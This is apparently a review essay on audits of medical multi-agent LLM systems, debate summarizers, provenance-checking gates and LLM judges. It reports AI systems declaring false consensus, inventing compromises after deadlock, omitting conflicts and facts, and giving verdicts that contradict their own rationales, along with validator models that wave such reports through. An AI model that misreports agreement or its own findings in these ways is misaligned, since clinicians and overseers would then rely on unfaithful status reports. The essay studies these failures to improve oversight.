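*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examines six systems in which several agents act as doctors discussing a case. In MAC, a supervisor reads the discussion and decides whether a consensus exists. In ColaCare and MedAgents, a chair drafts a joint conclusion and the doctors review it until they agree or run out of rounds. ReConcile takes a vote weighted by the agents' confidence. In MDAgents and HealthcareAgent, a final decision-maker makes the decision from the reports it receives, although MDAgents sends simple cases to a single agent.

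The researchers first derived a list of ten failure types from logs of the systems. Two clinical experts then checked the list against 360 further logs and found no failures outside it. For the main audit, the six systems answered 100 questions from each of six medical datasets with each of four underlying models, giving 14,400 cases. An auditor model, Gemini-3-Flash, read the exchanges at fixed points and flagged failures without affecting the outcome. Four of the ten types concern the step where a system combines opinions or makes its decision.

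| Failure at the decision step | What happens | Share of audited cases |
|---|---|---|
| Authority bias | The system follows an agent because of its role, without checking the evidence | 28.76% |
| Self-contradiction | The system draws different conclusions from the same findings in different rounds | 18.53% of cases with rounds to compare |
| Contradiction neglect | The system accepts a shared answer although the arguments for it are incompatible | 5.48% |
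| Minority suppression | A correct minority view appears, but the system keeps the wrong majority answer | 5.11% |

To test the auditor, clinical experts reviewed 200 flagged steps and 200 unflagged ones, spread evenly over the ten failure types. They rejected 48 of the flags and found six failures it had missed. About three in four flags were correct, so the percentages in the table are rough. Even a few misses in the sample matter for the rarer failures, because the auditor left the great majority of all steps unflagged.

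Most of these failures are not misreports. A chair may follow the radiologist's opinion because of the job title and still describe the vote accurately. In one case, two specialists kept answer A after re-examining a pelvic CT scan, but the chair chose B because the agent labelled Radiology had chosen it. The chair reasoned poorly, but it would have reported the vote accurately if it had recorded "consensus: false".

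Contradiction neglect is closer to the problem of a misleading consensus field. In one case, three specialists all chose option E but relied on incompatible staging rules for how far a cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. The chair described the differences as variations in terminology. If it had compared only the option letters, it would have correctly reported that all three chose E. But the three arguments can't all be sound, because incompatible rules can't all be right. A clinician who treats the result as three independent confirmations is overestimating the support for it.

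In another case, the reviewing agent made a false statement about the arguments themselves. Agents had linked the same sign in a patient's skull to opposite directions of rotation of the sphenoid, a bone at the base of the skull. The reviewing agent wrote that the analyses were consistent, and the contradiction passed into the final answer. Zhu and colleagues class this as an unresolved conflict in the discussion, a type they found in 9.33% of cases. That figure isn't a rate of misreports, because not every such case includes a false claim of consistency.

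The auditor flagged contradiction neglect in 3.39% of first-round syntheses, 53.23% of second-round ones and 69.79% of third-round ones. This increase may not mean that chairs become more careless, because ColaCare and MedAgents stop once the doctors agree. The later rounds therefore contain the contested cases, which have more contradictions to overlook. Still, a consensus declared in the third round of such a system deserves a closer look than one declared in the first.

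The audit did not score the supervisor's yes-or-no decision in MAC as a separate field. It checked the supervisor for all of the four failures in the table except contradiction neglect. There is therefore still no measurement of how often a chair in these systems declares a consensus when the doctors' answers differ.

### Same answer, different reasons

Wang and Yang (2026), in *The Consistency Illusion*, tried to measure how closely agents' reasoning matches when they choose the same answer. They give the example of three agents that all recommend atropine, the correct first treatment for a patient whose slow heartbeat is causing symptoms. One agent explains that atropine stimulates β1 receptors, another that it blocks M2 receptors, and the third that it inhibits the enzyme acetylcholinesterase. Only the M2 explanation is right, but a field that compares only the recommended treatments would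 show unanimous agreement.

Their metric, CARA (short for Cross-Agent Reasoning Alignment), first selects the agents that gave the majority answer and splits each one's reasoning into steps. It then scores every pairing of a step r from one agent with a step s from another:

score(r, s) = −1 if a classifier finds a contradiction; otherwise, the similarity in meaning between r and s

CARA gives each step the score of its best match in the other agent's reasoning. It then averages these scores in both directions and over all pairs of agents, and rescales the result to between 0 and 1. Wang and Yang also report a contradiction rate, the share of best matches that the classifier marks as contradictions.

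They had three copies of Qwen 2.5 72B answer questions from two medical datasets, first alone and then after one round of debate.

| | MedQA, before and after debate | MedThink-Bench, before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction rate | 10.4% → 3.5% | 14.4% → 5.4% |
| Similarity of reasoning steps | 0.801 → 0.787 | 0.801 → 0.769 |
| CARA score | 0.895 → 0.892 | 0.896 → 0.881 |
| Questions on which no two agents agreed | 0.4% → 15.2% | 5.6% → 14.2% |

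After debate, the agents contradicted one another less, but their reasoning became less similar. Wang and Yang call this combination the consistency illusion. The drop in the CARA score, relative to agents that voted without debating, was too small to distinguish from zero on MedQA and modest on MedThink-Bench. It was large for Llama 3.3 70B, though the researchers tested that model on only 100 questions.

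The evidence that debate reduces contradictions is weaker than the evidence that it lowers the CARA score on MedThink-Bench. CARA can't score a question on which all three agents disagree, and debate created many of these. When Wang and Yang assumed the worst about the unscored questions, the contradiction rate was higher after debate than after independent voting. For the CARA score after debate to match that of independent voting, the unscored questions would have to average about 0.98, far above the 0.881 average of the scored ones.

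The contradiction rate can also miss direct contradictions, because CARA scores each step only against its best match. For example, one agent may write "atropine blocks M2 receptors" and a second may write "atropine stimulates β1 receptors", which contradicts it. If the second agent also writes that atropine raises the heart rate, CARA may match the first agent's step with that sentence and record no contradiction.

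A low CARA score does not prove that the agents' reasoning is incompatible either. Wang and Yang examined the 50 lowest-scoring MedQA questions that the agents answered correctly after debate. In 23, the agents gave different arguments that did not conflict, and in 11, an agent adopted the majority answer without any reasoning. Only two involved contradictory facts. Different arguments for the same answer can even be a good sign, since they may be separate reasons to believe it. When three medically trained annotators rated 50 pairs of explanations, their ratings correlated only weakly with CARA (0.26), partly because most pairs had similar scores. CARA is therefore better suited to choosing cases for a person to read than to filling in a "reasons agree" field.

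Wang and Yang also tested a stricter debate format. Each agent had to make a specific claim, name the medical fact that supported it, and agree with, dispute or extend a particular claim by another agent. On MedQA, the similarity of the agents' reasoning rose from 0.835 to 0.912 during the debate. The contradiction rate fell only from 11.7% to 9.8%, well above the 3.5% after ordinary debate. Among the 50 lowest-scoring correct answers, the number with contradictory facts rose from 2 to 12.

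Most likely, the format brings out conflicts that vaguer explanations hide. Qwen's accuracy was 2.4 percentage points lower with the format on both datasets, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But the format gives a chair specific claims to compare, so a developer could replace the single consensus field with two, one for whether the agents chose the same answer and one for whether their stated reasons are compatible. In the lymph-node case, the first field would have been true and the second false.

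## Debate summaries that invent a compromise

In the lymph-node case, the chair misdescribed the three specialists' arguments, but all three had chosen the same answer. When a debate ends in deadlock, a summarizer can report a compromise that none of the debaters accepted. Masłowski and Chudziak (2026) call this fabricated consensus in *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus*. The debate log contradicts the summary, so this is a misreport rather than a false consensus. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) note in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* that summaries of conflicting reviews can also suggest agreement that does not exist, though some strong models handled the disagreement reasonably well.

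### A crisis committee and a gate on its report

The experiment simulates a crisis-management committee with a fixed budget. It uses a testbed from a companion paper, *Decoupling Thought from Speech* (Masłowski and Chudziak, 2026), and runs 90 debates, 30 on each of three emergencies, including a blackout and a biocontainment crisis. Three agents defend mutually exclusive policies. One tries to preserve the core of the system, one vetoes any sacrifice made as a means to an end, and one puts order first. Before speaking, each agent writes a private plan based on documents about its own doctrine. The software injects shocks, such as lost information or a forced trade-off, to push the agents into deadlock.

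After the debate, a summarizer (Gemini 3 Flash) writes the committee's report. Its prompt steers it towards a consensus and does not offer "no consensus" as a possible answer. Masłowski and Chudziak chose this to imitate settings where someone has to recommend something under time pressure. Their Active Provenance Gate stands between the summarizer and publication:

1. Software freezes the record, which consists of the public transcript, the documents the agents retrieved and their private notes. Nothing outside it counts as evidence.
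2. The summarizer drafts the report.
3. A second model, the validator (Gemini 3.1 Pro), tests each sentence for entailment, meaning whether the sentence follows from the record. It returns a verdict, a score and a list of unsupported sentences.
4. If the score is too low, the software sends the summarizer a hint to remove or neutralize those sentences. The summarizer gets up to three attempts.
5. The software publishes a draft that reaches the threshold. If none does, it issues a divergence report, which lists the unresolved claims and the sources that conflict.

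The score, which Masłowski and Chudziak call provenance fidelity, is

PF = supported sentences / all sentences

and the threshold is 0.95. In a report of fewer than 20 sentences, every sentence therefore needs support, since even 18 out of 19 is only 0.947. A 20-sentence report can contain one unsupported sentence and still pass, even if that sentence is "The committee agreed on a phased plan."

The validator's verdict and score are status fields too, and they can contradict each other. If the validator approves a report but gives it a score below 0.95, the software ignores the verdict and blocks the report. This safeguard is sensible, but the validator also writes the score, after splitting the text into sentences in its own way. Code could instead count the sentences and subtract those listed as unsupported. Masłowski and Chudziak used fixed rules to split sentences only for the scores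 they calculated afterwards.

### Low support even when conflict was low

| | High conflict | Low conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Average support, first draft | 0.288 | 0.183 |
| Average support after repair | 0.617 | 0.586 |
| Reports still blocked | 75% | 60% |

Repair more than doubled the average support, but the gate still blocked most reports. Under low conflict, the 40% that passed must have scored at least 0.95, so the overall average implies that the other 60% averaged only about a third. The same calculation gives an average of about a half for the reports blocked under high conflict. A slightly lower threshold would probably not have released most of the blocked reports.

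The reports that recovered kept 97.3% of their length but overlapped little in meaning with their first drafts, so the summarizer had evidently rewritten them rather than just deleting the bad sentences. The published version may therefore no longer contain the first draft's recommendation.

These scores reflect all unsupported sentences, whatever the reason, and the study doesn't separately count sentences that claim agreement, so the scores don't give a rate of invented compromises. In a constructed example, a ten-sentence report contains three accurate sentences about the agents' positions, two that invent an agreement, two recommendations and three general remarks about the need to act quickly. If only the first three follow from the record, the score is 0.30, close to the study's average for high conflict. Deleting both invented agreements raises the score to three out of eight, or 0.375.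 The gate would still block the report, even though the report would no longer misstate what the committee decided.

The gate's rules allow the summarizer to compress the record, expose conflicts and draw logical deductions. But the prompt pushes it to recommend a course of action, and a new recommendation rarely follows logically from three incompatible positions. A strict validator would mark "start with the hospitals and review in six hours" as unsupported, even if it were good advice and the report clearly presented it as the summarizer's own.

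The scores for low conflict suggest that something like this happened often. If deadlock were the main cause of unsupported sentences, first drafts should have had more support when the agents disagreed less. Instead, support averaged 0.183 under low conflict and 0.288 under severe conflict. These averages are evidence against Masłowski and Chudziak's own conclusion that an ordinary summarizer works as intended under low conflict and becomes unreliable under severe conflict. The share of reports that were blocked does fit their conclusion, at 75% under severe conflict and 60% under low conflict. That difference shows that severe conflict made reports harder to repair, but it doesn't explain why the first drafts had so little support.

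### A summarizer with no way to report disagreement

The comparison is weaker still because the summarizer cannot report "no consensus" itself. The system can report a deadlock, but only after the summarizer's drafts have failed. The study does not test an ungated version of the same summarizer that is allowed to report that the agents did not agree, so it cannot show how much the gate adds.

Other experiments suggest that permission can matter a great deal. In *Depth and Autonomy*, Sanaei and Rajabzadeh (2025) asked GPT-5 to list evidence of bicameralism (a two-chamber legislature) in a seventh-century document, running each version of the prompt 50 times.

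| Number of items requested | Average listed, no way out | Average listed when the prompt allowed "There is no evidence for that!" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 7.36 | 0.16 |
| 0 to 10 | 5.26 | 0.00 |

The second row matters most for designers of status fields. Zero was already a permitted answer, yet GPT-5 listed more than five items on average until the prompt spelled out the alternative. Adding "none" to the allowed values of a "consensus" field may therefore do little unless the prompt also explains when to use it.

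The effect varies by model. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026), models had to judge a patient's pain from a transcript with no usable information about it. Removing the explicit permission to abstain raised the smallest model's fabrication score from 0.025 to 0.159, but the other models were not sensitive to the wording.

*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) examines questions on which models chose "Unknown" when the prompt offered it. With that option removed, the models answered about 66% of these questions correctly, whereas guessing would have yielded 50%. When asked why they had abstained, the models attributed at least 94.6% of the cases to the question being unanswerable. A summarizer with a "no consensus" option might likewise overuse it and then explain its choice poorly. Sanaei and Rajabzadeh's test can't reveal such overuse, because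 "no evidence" was always the right answer.

Telling a model to acknowledge conflict seems to help less than giving it another answer to choose. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) had models write three-paragraph reports on 100 topics from documents that contradicted one another. They scored each report by the share of its claims that some documents supported and others contradicted, so lower is better. GPT-5.4-Mini scored 0.513 with a plain prompt, 0.504 when told to hedge and acknowledge conflicts, and 0.502 with detailed rules for doing so. Qwen3-32B did slightly worse with the detailed rules than with the plain prompt.

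The scoring may explain part of this poor result. If a report states that source A claims one thing and source B the opposite, the score can count both halves as contested claims, even though the reader learns about the dispute. Liu and colleagues suggest this as a reason detailed rules did not help. As with the gate, scoring claims in isolation can penalise a report that is fair as a whole.

Another way to test a compromise is to show it to the agents. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a moderator produced a coherent synthesis in 82% of debates. When the researchers showed the agents this synthesis, none rejected it outright, but each wanted a different change, so no debate reached full consensus. Any summary that reported agreement at that point would have been wrong. The researchers then combined the changes into one proposal and allowed the agents only to accept or reject it. Full consensus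 rose to 95.1% (78 of 82 debates), presumably in part because the proposal was better and in part because the agents could no longer ask for changes.

### The validator test

Masłowski and Chudziak also tested whether the summarizer's own model could check the summaries. When Gemini 3 Flash served as both summarizer and validator, it approved 85.6% of unsafe compromises. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same texts an average score of 0.300 and rejected 63.3% of the outputs the study classed as irreconcilable.

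The reported sample size does not fit the 85.6% approval rate. Masłowski and Chudziak describe the test as 30 runs, but 25 approvals out of 30 would be 83.3% and 26 would be 86.7%. The rate does match 77 of 90, and the full dataset has 90 debates. The 63.3% figure fits either sample size, since it could be 19 of 30 or 57 of 90.

The stronger validator's two results also seem inconsistent. If 36.7% of the texts passed with scores of at least 0.95, the average would be at least about 0.35 even if every other text scored zero, but the reported average is 0.300. Perhaps the two figures cover different sets of texts, or the 63.3% counts the validator's own verdicts before the software overrules them. In the second case, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have approved some texts despite giving them failing scores.

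It's also unclear how to tell whether an approval was wrong. Masłowski and Chudziak used a model's judgement as the reference, without human labels for comparison, and acknowledge that this risks circularity. The 85.6% may therefore measure how often a weaker model disagrees with a stronger one. They read the result as evidence against using the same model for writing and checking, but the replacement validator was a stronger model as well as a different one. Separating the two explanations would require a validator of similar strength from another family.

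### What readers made of the reports

Masłowski and Chudziak showed 33 participants, mostly students or graduates in technical subjects, the raw debate logs from two scenarios, with an ordinary summary and the gate's output for each. Two thirds found the ordinary summary more fluent and diplomatic. In the deadlocked scenario, 25 of the 33 (75.8%) judged the gate's divergence report more faithful to the evidence, though with so small a sample the true share could be anywhere from about 59% to 87%.

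Participants also rated their trust in each report on a five-point scale. In the deadlocked scenario, the divergence report averaged 3.27 and the invented compromise 2.45. The 0.82-point difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0039, 95% interval roughly 0.3 to 1.4). In the other scenario, on energy allocation, trust in the two reports was similar.

The result is encouraging for designers who worry that users will resent a report of failure. But the participants had the debate log, so they could see that the agents had not agreed. A manager who receives only the summary has much less evidence of this and might well prefer the more fluent text. The comparison also used only one deadlocked debate, so the result could depend on these particular reports.

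### Facts that disappear during the discussion

A report can have a perfect support score and still hide a disagreement, because the score measures only whether the report adds anything to the record, not whether it omits anything. If the summarizer leaves out the one agent that objected, every remaining sentence may still follow from the record, which gives a score of 1.0.

Some of the omission happens before the summarizer starts. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DelibTrace, a framework that tracks individual facts through a discussion. The study used 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 questions based on news articles. GPT-5 split the background of each issue into short factual statements and marked as critical those whose omission could change how someone judges the issue. Each agent received some of the facts and an assigned "yes" or "no" position.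 The agents then discussed the issue for three rounds, and after each round a model checked which facts still appeared in their messages.

The table shows the share of critical facts that still appeared in at least one agent's message after three rounds, when every agent could read all the others' messages.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.5% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 76.7% | 64.8% |
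| Qwen 3.5 | 78.3% | 71.5% |

The agents had expressed nearly all of the critical facts before the discussion, but between about 22% and more than 72% of them then disappeared, depending on the model and communication pattern. Some of this loss comes from rewriting an answer several times, so Wan and colleagues also ran three rounds without interaction. On news questions, GPT-4.1 lost 19.2% of critical facts in those rounds, compared with 67.8% in discussion.

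A fact counts as lost here when it is missing from the latest messages, even if it remains in the log of an earlier round. Agents may see no need to repeat it. An aggregator that reads the full transcript could still recover the fact, but one that receives only the final positions could not. The labels are also somewhat subjective, as human annotators agreed only moderately (0.541) about which facts were critical.

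The facts that remained after three rounds were more abstract than those that were dropped, which may explain why they could mislead. GPT-5 judged that the remaining facts gave a misleading picture of the issue in 64.5% of moral dilemmas and 58.4% of news questions. When it considered only the facts that all agents still mentioned, the rate was around 90% or higher. A summarizer that reports only the common ground would rely on this much poorer set of facts.

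Wan and colleagues also tested the group on less controversial dilemmas that a single model had judged correctly with the full background. After discussion, the group's final judgement was wrong in 19.2% of them. The researchers attribute this to lost facts, but the test cannot isolate that cause because the agents started with partial evidence and assigned positions. The single model had also been right in every selected case, so the group could only match it or do worse.

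Mixing models from different companies slowed the loss of critical facts. On news questions, groups of GPT, Gemini and Qwen models kept 59.8% of these facts, compared with 35.7% for groups of different GPT versions. Prompting agents to be stubborn preserved more disagreement but did little to retain facts.

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), a panel of judge models was unanimous on 25% of items before debate, and one round of debate nearly eliminated dissent. A summary based on the votes after debate would accurately report near-unanimity but omit the earlier disagreement, so an aggregator also needs the votes from before the debate.

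The discussion can also add false material. When Wan and colleagues gave one agent fabricated news, 58.9% of the final outputs in fully connected groups repeated some of it. The Active Provenance Gate is not designed to catch this, because it checks a report against the debate record, which would contain the fabricated claim.

### Choosing a side without mentioning the conflict

A summarizer that has to turn incompatible positions into one text may also pick a side without mentioning that there was a choice. Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Silent Arbitration* by giving models two opposing personas in one prompt, with equal authority and no rule for choosing between them. For example, a model had to be both a bold risk-taker and a cautious risk-avoider, and then answer whether it would bet a day's income at the horse races. The study tested five small to mid-sized models on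 eight pairs of personas, with 20 tasks for each pair.

| How the response treated the conflict | Asked directly whether the personas are compatible | Doing an ordinary task |
|---|---|---|
| Stated that they are incompatible | 33% | 7% |
| Mentioned a tension only | 63% | 43% |
| Did not mention any conflict | 4% | 50% |

The models could usually identify the conflict, since they raised it in 96% of their answers when asked directly. They did not mention it in half of the ordinary tasks. A direct question prompts a model to look for a problem, and some of the tasks may not have needed a warning, so the 50% is not a rate of misreports. But it shows that a model's silence about a conflict is weak evidence that it found none.

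A separate judge model classified how the responses handled the two personas. One persona dominated in 45% of responses, 30% offered a compromise, and most of the rest presented the two sides separately. But 35% of the compromises still leaned towards one persona. When the prompt combined a buyer and a seller, 62% of the 136 compromises favoured the buyer. The overall share that leaned depends on the judge, as a second model placed 54% of the responses it classed as compromises away from the midpoint. A field such as "resolution: compromise" could therefore be a defensible description of a text's form but still mislead readers about its content.

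Models more often presented both sides separately when the prompt listed the personas separately, and more often let one side dominate when it merged the personas' traits into one description. These differences in framing changed the mix of responses almost nine times as much as simple paraphrases did. If the same holds for conflicting answers, which Lee and colleagues did not test, a pipeline should pass each agent's answer to the summarizer under that agent's name rather than blend the answers into one digest.

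Newer and larger models also leave conflicts out. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, documents that contradicted facts the models could reliably recall. On multiple-choice questions, the models flagged the conflict in only about a third of their short justifications. In a second experiment with realistic tasks, they flagged nearly all of the least plausible false documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, which users are also least likely to catch.

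Some of the missing warnings were in the models' reasoning. In the multiple-choice test, Gemini and two open-weight models noted the conflict in their reasoning substantially more often than in the justification shown to users. For these models, a developer could find some undisclosed conflicts by also reading the reasoning. This check would be less useful for Claude, which flagged far more conflicts in its justifications than in its reasoning.

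## Judges whose verdict contradicts their own reasons

When a judge model returns a verdict with a rationale, software acts on the verdict, but the rationale explains what the judge found and why it matters. In a constructed example, a model reviews a function that should return the largest number in a list. It writes that the function compares every element and returns the maximum, as required, but then gives the verdict NO. The pipeline rejects the function, although anyone who read the rationale would have accepted it.

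A verdict that contradicts the judge's own rationale is a misreport, whichever of the two is right, because the verdict field should summarize the rationale. A judge can also reach a wrong verdict and give reasons that fully support it. This error appears to be far more common, and comparing the verdict with the rationale would not reveal it.

### Contradictions in code review

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models short Python functions and descriptions of what each function should do. The models had to judge, without running the code, whether it met the description. Every task had a correct version and a version with a bug. Jin and Chen asked for only a verdict in one prompt and for a verdict followed by an explanation in another. In the most detailed prompt, they asked for a verdict and, if it was NO, an explanation and corrected code.

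GPT-4o then compared each verdict with its explanation, without judging the code, and labelled the pair "consistent", "contradiction" or "unclear". The table gives the published counts of inconsistent explanations, meaning those labelled "contradiction" or "unclear". The counts were published without totals, so the percentages use totals inferred from the models' error rates and assume that GPT-4o labelled every output. HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs are sets of programming tasks.

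| Judge and benchmark | Outputs per prompt | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval | 328 | 11 (3.4%) | 17 (5.2%) |
| GPT-4o, MBPP | 1,026 | 10 (1.0%) | 17 (1.7%) |
| GPT-4o, QuixBugs | 80 | 3 (3.8%) | 5 (6.3%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, MBPP | 1,066 | 60 (5.6%) | 89 (8.3%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, HumanEval | 328 | 44 (13.4%) | 23 (7.0%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, MBPP | 1,066 | 141 (13.2%) | 97 (9.1%) |
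| Gemini 2.0 Flash, QuixBugs | 80 | 0 | 8 (10.0%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, QuixBugs | 80 | 4 (5.0%) | 16 (20.0%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1, QuixBugs | 80 | 2 (2.5%) | 18 (22.5%) |

All five models are old by late-2026 standards, so these rates are a poor guide to current judges. The more detailed prompt did not always raise the rate, since Gemini's fell on the two larger benchmarks. GPT-4o's rise on HumanEval, from 11 to 17, is small enough to be due to chance.

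Mistral's rise on QuixBugs, from 2 to 18, is too large for that, but the detailed prompt may account for it. The prompt asked for an explanation only after a NO, and the error rates imply that Mistral accepted 26 of the 80 programs. If Mistral gave no reasons for those, GPT-4o may have labelled some of them "unclear". The same could be true of Llama, which accepted 21.

The combined counts include unclear explanations, so outright contradictions are rarer than those totals. Across both prompts and all benchmarks, GPT-4o contradicted itself in 61 of about 2,870 outputs (2.1%) and gave unclear explanations in two more. Gemini contradicted itself in 147 of about 2,950 outputs (5.0%) and gave unclear explanations in another 166. Llama had 98 contradictions (3.3%) and Mistral had 158 (5.4%). GPT-4o labelled its own explanations as well as those of the other models, which may have lowered its rate.

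The effect on a pipeline depends on which way the verdict contradicts the explanation. In 93% of GPT-4o's contradictions, it rejected code that its explanation described as correct. That wastes a developer's time, but the code gets another look. In 88% of Gemini's contradictions, it accepted code while describing a defect. The pipeline then lets the code through, because nobody reads the explanation.

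Contradictions are still a small part of the problem. With the detailed prompt, GPT-4o rejected 120 of the 164 correct HumanEval functions. Only 17 of its explanations were inconsistent with their verdicts, so at least 103 of the rejections (86%) came with an explanation that supported the wrong verdict. Across all five models, Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for wrong rejections. In nearly half, the model claimed an error in the algorithm, often without giving an input on which the code would fail. In 14.1%, it relied on a requirement that was not in the description.

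A developer can also compare the verdict with the judge's proposed fix. If the "corrected" function behaves exactly like the original, the fix contradicts the NO. Jin and Chen ran both versions through tests and changed the verdict to YES if the original passed and the fix either behaved the same or broke something. On HumanEval, this reduced the average share of correct functions rejected from 54.8% to 16.3%. That result somewhat overstates the benefit because the tests included the benchmark's own, which the correct functions pass by design. A real project may not have such complete tests, although a program can still compare the two versions' outputs without knowing which are right.

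A correct verdict can also come with poor reasons. When the models correctly rejected buggy code, their explanations matched the recorded symptom, such as incorrect output, at least 91% of the time. They matched the recorded type of bug only 38% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark.

In one published example, a function that should count the digits of a number loops until the number equals 12 instead of 0. The judge rightly rejected it and said that the loop stops too early on three test inputs. That is true of 12345, which becomes 12 after three steps. But if the loop removes the last digit each time, as such functions normally do, the other two inputs (11223305 and 4123459) never become 12, and the loop runs forever. Jin and Chen accept the judge's description of the symptom and object only to how it classifies the bug. A developer who trusted the explanation would look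 for wrong counts and might not expect the program to hang.

### Wrong verdicts with supporting reasons

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a judge's reasons support its verdict when that verdict is wrong. The benchmark has 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. For each pair, a person chose response A, response B or a tie on five criteria, including truthfulness and overall quality, and wrote a reason for each choice. Twelve models then judged the same pairs, writing a rationale before each verdict. A verdict counts as wrong if it differs from the person's choice. Only one person labelled each pair, with a later review, so some of these verdicts may be defensible.

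The researchers used a small entailment model to find out which verdict a rationale supports. For each rationale, the model scored three statements: that A is better than B, that B is better than A, and that they are equally good. The researchers took the highest-scoring statement as the implied verdict and compared it with the verdict the judge had given.

When a judge's verdict was wrong, the verdict implied by its rationale matched it in 65.8% of cases, with A, B and tie weighted equally. When the verdict was correct, the match was about 76%. Part of the match could come from rationales that announce the winner, so the researchers also removed every sentence that expressed a preference or equality. Among the rationales that still had text, the match for wrong verdicts fell from 64.4% to 59.0%, so the remaining sentences still tended to support the judge's choice.

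Much of the other 34.2% comes from the entailment model's own errors rather than from contradictions. On human rationales, the model identified the writer's choice with 81% to 88% accuracy in six languages, but only 56% in Yoruba. It classified all 13 Yoruba rationales in which the writer said response B was best in every respect as favouring A. The researchers left Yoruba out of these averages.

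They also had people read 390 of the judges' rationales in English, Norwegian and Urdu without seeing the responses. The entailment model's labels matched these readers' labels on 72% of the rationales (kappa 0.58). When two people read the same rationale, they agreed 92% of the time.

| Rationales for wrong verdicts | Human readers | Entailment model |
|---|---|---|
| Implied the judge's own verdict | 87% | 70% |
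| Implied the correct verdict | 2% | 14% |

By this measure, judges support their wrong verdicts more often than the headline figure suggests. The readers recovered the judge's choice 85% of the time when the verdict was correct, with no clear difference when it was wrong. A consistent rationale therefore gave them almost no information about whether the verdict was right.

The published percentages also give a rough estimate of how often the rationale and the verdict conflict. The readers' choice matched the judge's verdict in about 334 of the 390 cases, and in 30 they could not tell which response the rationale favoured. That leaves about 26 rationales, or 7%, that seemed to support a different verdict. Some of these are probably reading errors or close calls between a tie and a slight preference. The readers flagged reasoning that contradicted its own conclusion in only 1.8% of cases.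 These figures are similar to Jin and Chen's contradiction rates of 2% to 5%, although the tasks and methods are very different.

Comparisons between judges are less reliable. Human readers checked at most 39 rationales per judge, and the entailment model's labels matched theirs on 95% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's rationales but only 54% of Qwen3-32B's. Mikhailov and colleagues rank Gemini as the most self-consistent judge, at 86.9%, but part of its lead may come from writing that is easier for the entailment model to classify.

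### Reasons written before or after the verdict

A developer who wants fewer contradictions can ask a judge for its verdict before its reasons. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared this order with the reverse. The judges read answers to medical and scientific questions and decided whether each met a given criterion. The study covered eight settings, combining two judges (Qwen2.5-3B and gpt-oss-20b), answers from two small models, and two subject areas. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, then assessed whether each written critique supported the verdict.

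Putting the critique after the verdict gave more consistent pairs in seven of the eight settings. This is weaker evidence than eight separate experiments would give, because the settings share two judges and one auditor. Under the auditor's rule, the critique for a "true" verdict must support every required part of the criterion, while the critique for a "false" verdict need only identify one missing part. Judges that gave the verdict first tended to be more favourable to the answers, which for ordinary criteria means more "true" verdicts, the kind that is harder to support. The rule therefore probably does not explain their higher consistency.

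A simpler explanation is that the judge writes the critique to fit the verdict. A critique written after the verdict can't affect it. Suppose a judge chooses true or false by flipping a coin and then writes a persuasive defence of the result. Its critiques would always support its verdicts, so it would score as high on consistency as a careful judge, even though half of its verdicts on evenly balanced cases would be wrong.

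Biases can produce the same effect in real judges. When Mikhailov and colleagues swapped the order of the two responses, judges chose whichever came first both times in 15.0% of comparisons. The researchers did not ask for rationales in that test, but a judge defending both choices would argue that A is better and then that B is better. Each rationale could be consistent with its verdict even though at least one verdict would be wrong.

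The order in which a judge writes its critique and verdict is only a rough guide to the order in which it worked them out. Asking for the critique first does not guarantee that the verdict depends on it. Batra and colleagues' interrupted debaters had often settled on a new answer before they wrote any reasoning, and a judge could do the same. If a judge reasons privately before it answers, it may also have worked out its reasons before writing the verdict, even when the verdict appears first.

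Zhang and colleagues compared judges that gave the verdict first, gave the critique first, or gave no critique, counting the majority vote of three stronger models as the correct answer. Verdict first was the most accurate in five of the eight settings, which one might not expect if reasons written afterwards were merely decoration. Verdict first was also the more consistent order, but this does not show that consistency made the verdicts better.

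Verdict first was more accurate than critique first. It recognized more of the criteria that an answer met, but it missed more of the failures. To see why this matters, suppose an answer meets 80 of the 100 criteria it should meet.

| Judge | Met criteria recognized | Failures caught | Correct verdicts | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 64 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 78 | 6 |
| More lenient | 72 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 82 | 10 |

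The lenient judge is more accurate overall, but it lets through ten failures instead of six. It would be the worse choice for a pipeline that releases work marked PASS without further review.

Zhang and colleagues also trained small models with the judges' verdicts as the reward. The results were best in 12 of 16 comparisons when the judge gave its verdict before its critique. Most of the benefit may come from not writing a critique beforehand. With the weaker judge on science questions, for example, the trained model scored 0.302 with the critique first, 0.340 with no critique and 0.346 with the verdict first. With the stronger judge, the corresponding scores were 0.334, 0.332 and 0.334. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge can anchor its verdict on an inaccurate critique.

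They also count it as an advantage that verdict-first judges changed their verdicts less when the prompt asked for a stricter or more lenient standard of evidence. This is only partly an advantage, because a judge should change some verdicts when the standard changes. A judge that ignored the instruction completely would get a perfect score on this measure.

Asking a judge to explain its verdict can change the verdict, even when the explanation comes afterward. In Jin and Chen's study, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of correct HumanEval functions when asked only for a verdict, 58.5% when asked for a verdict and then an explanation, and 73.2% when also asked for a fix. The explanation could not have influenced the verdict, because the prompt asked for the verdict first. GPT-4o apparently judged more strictly because the prompt told it that it would have to explain itself.

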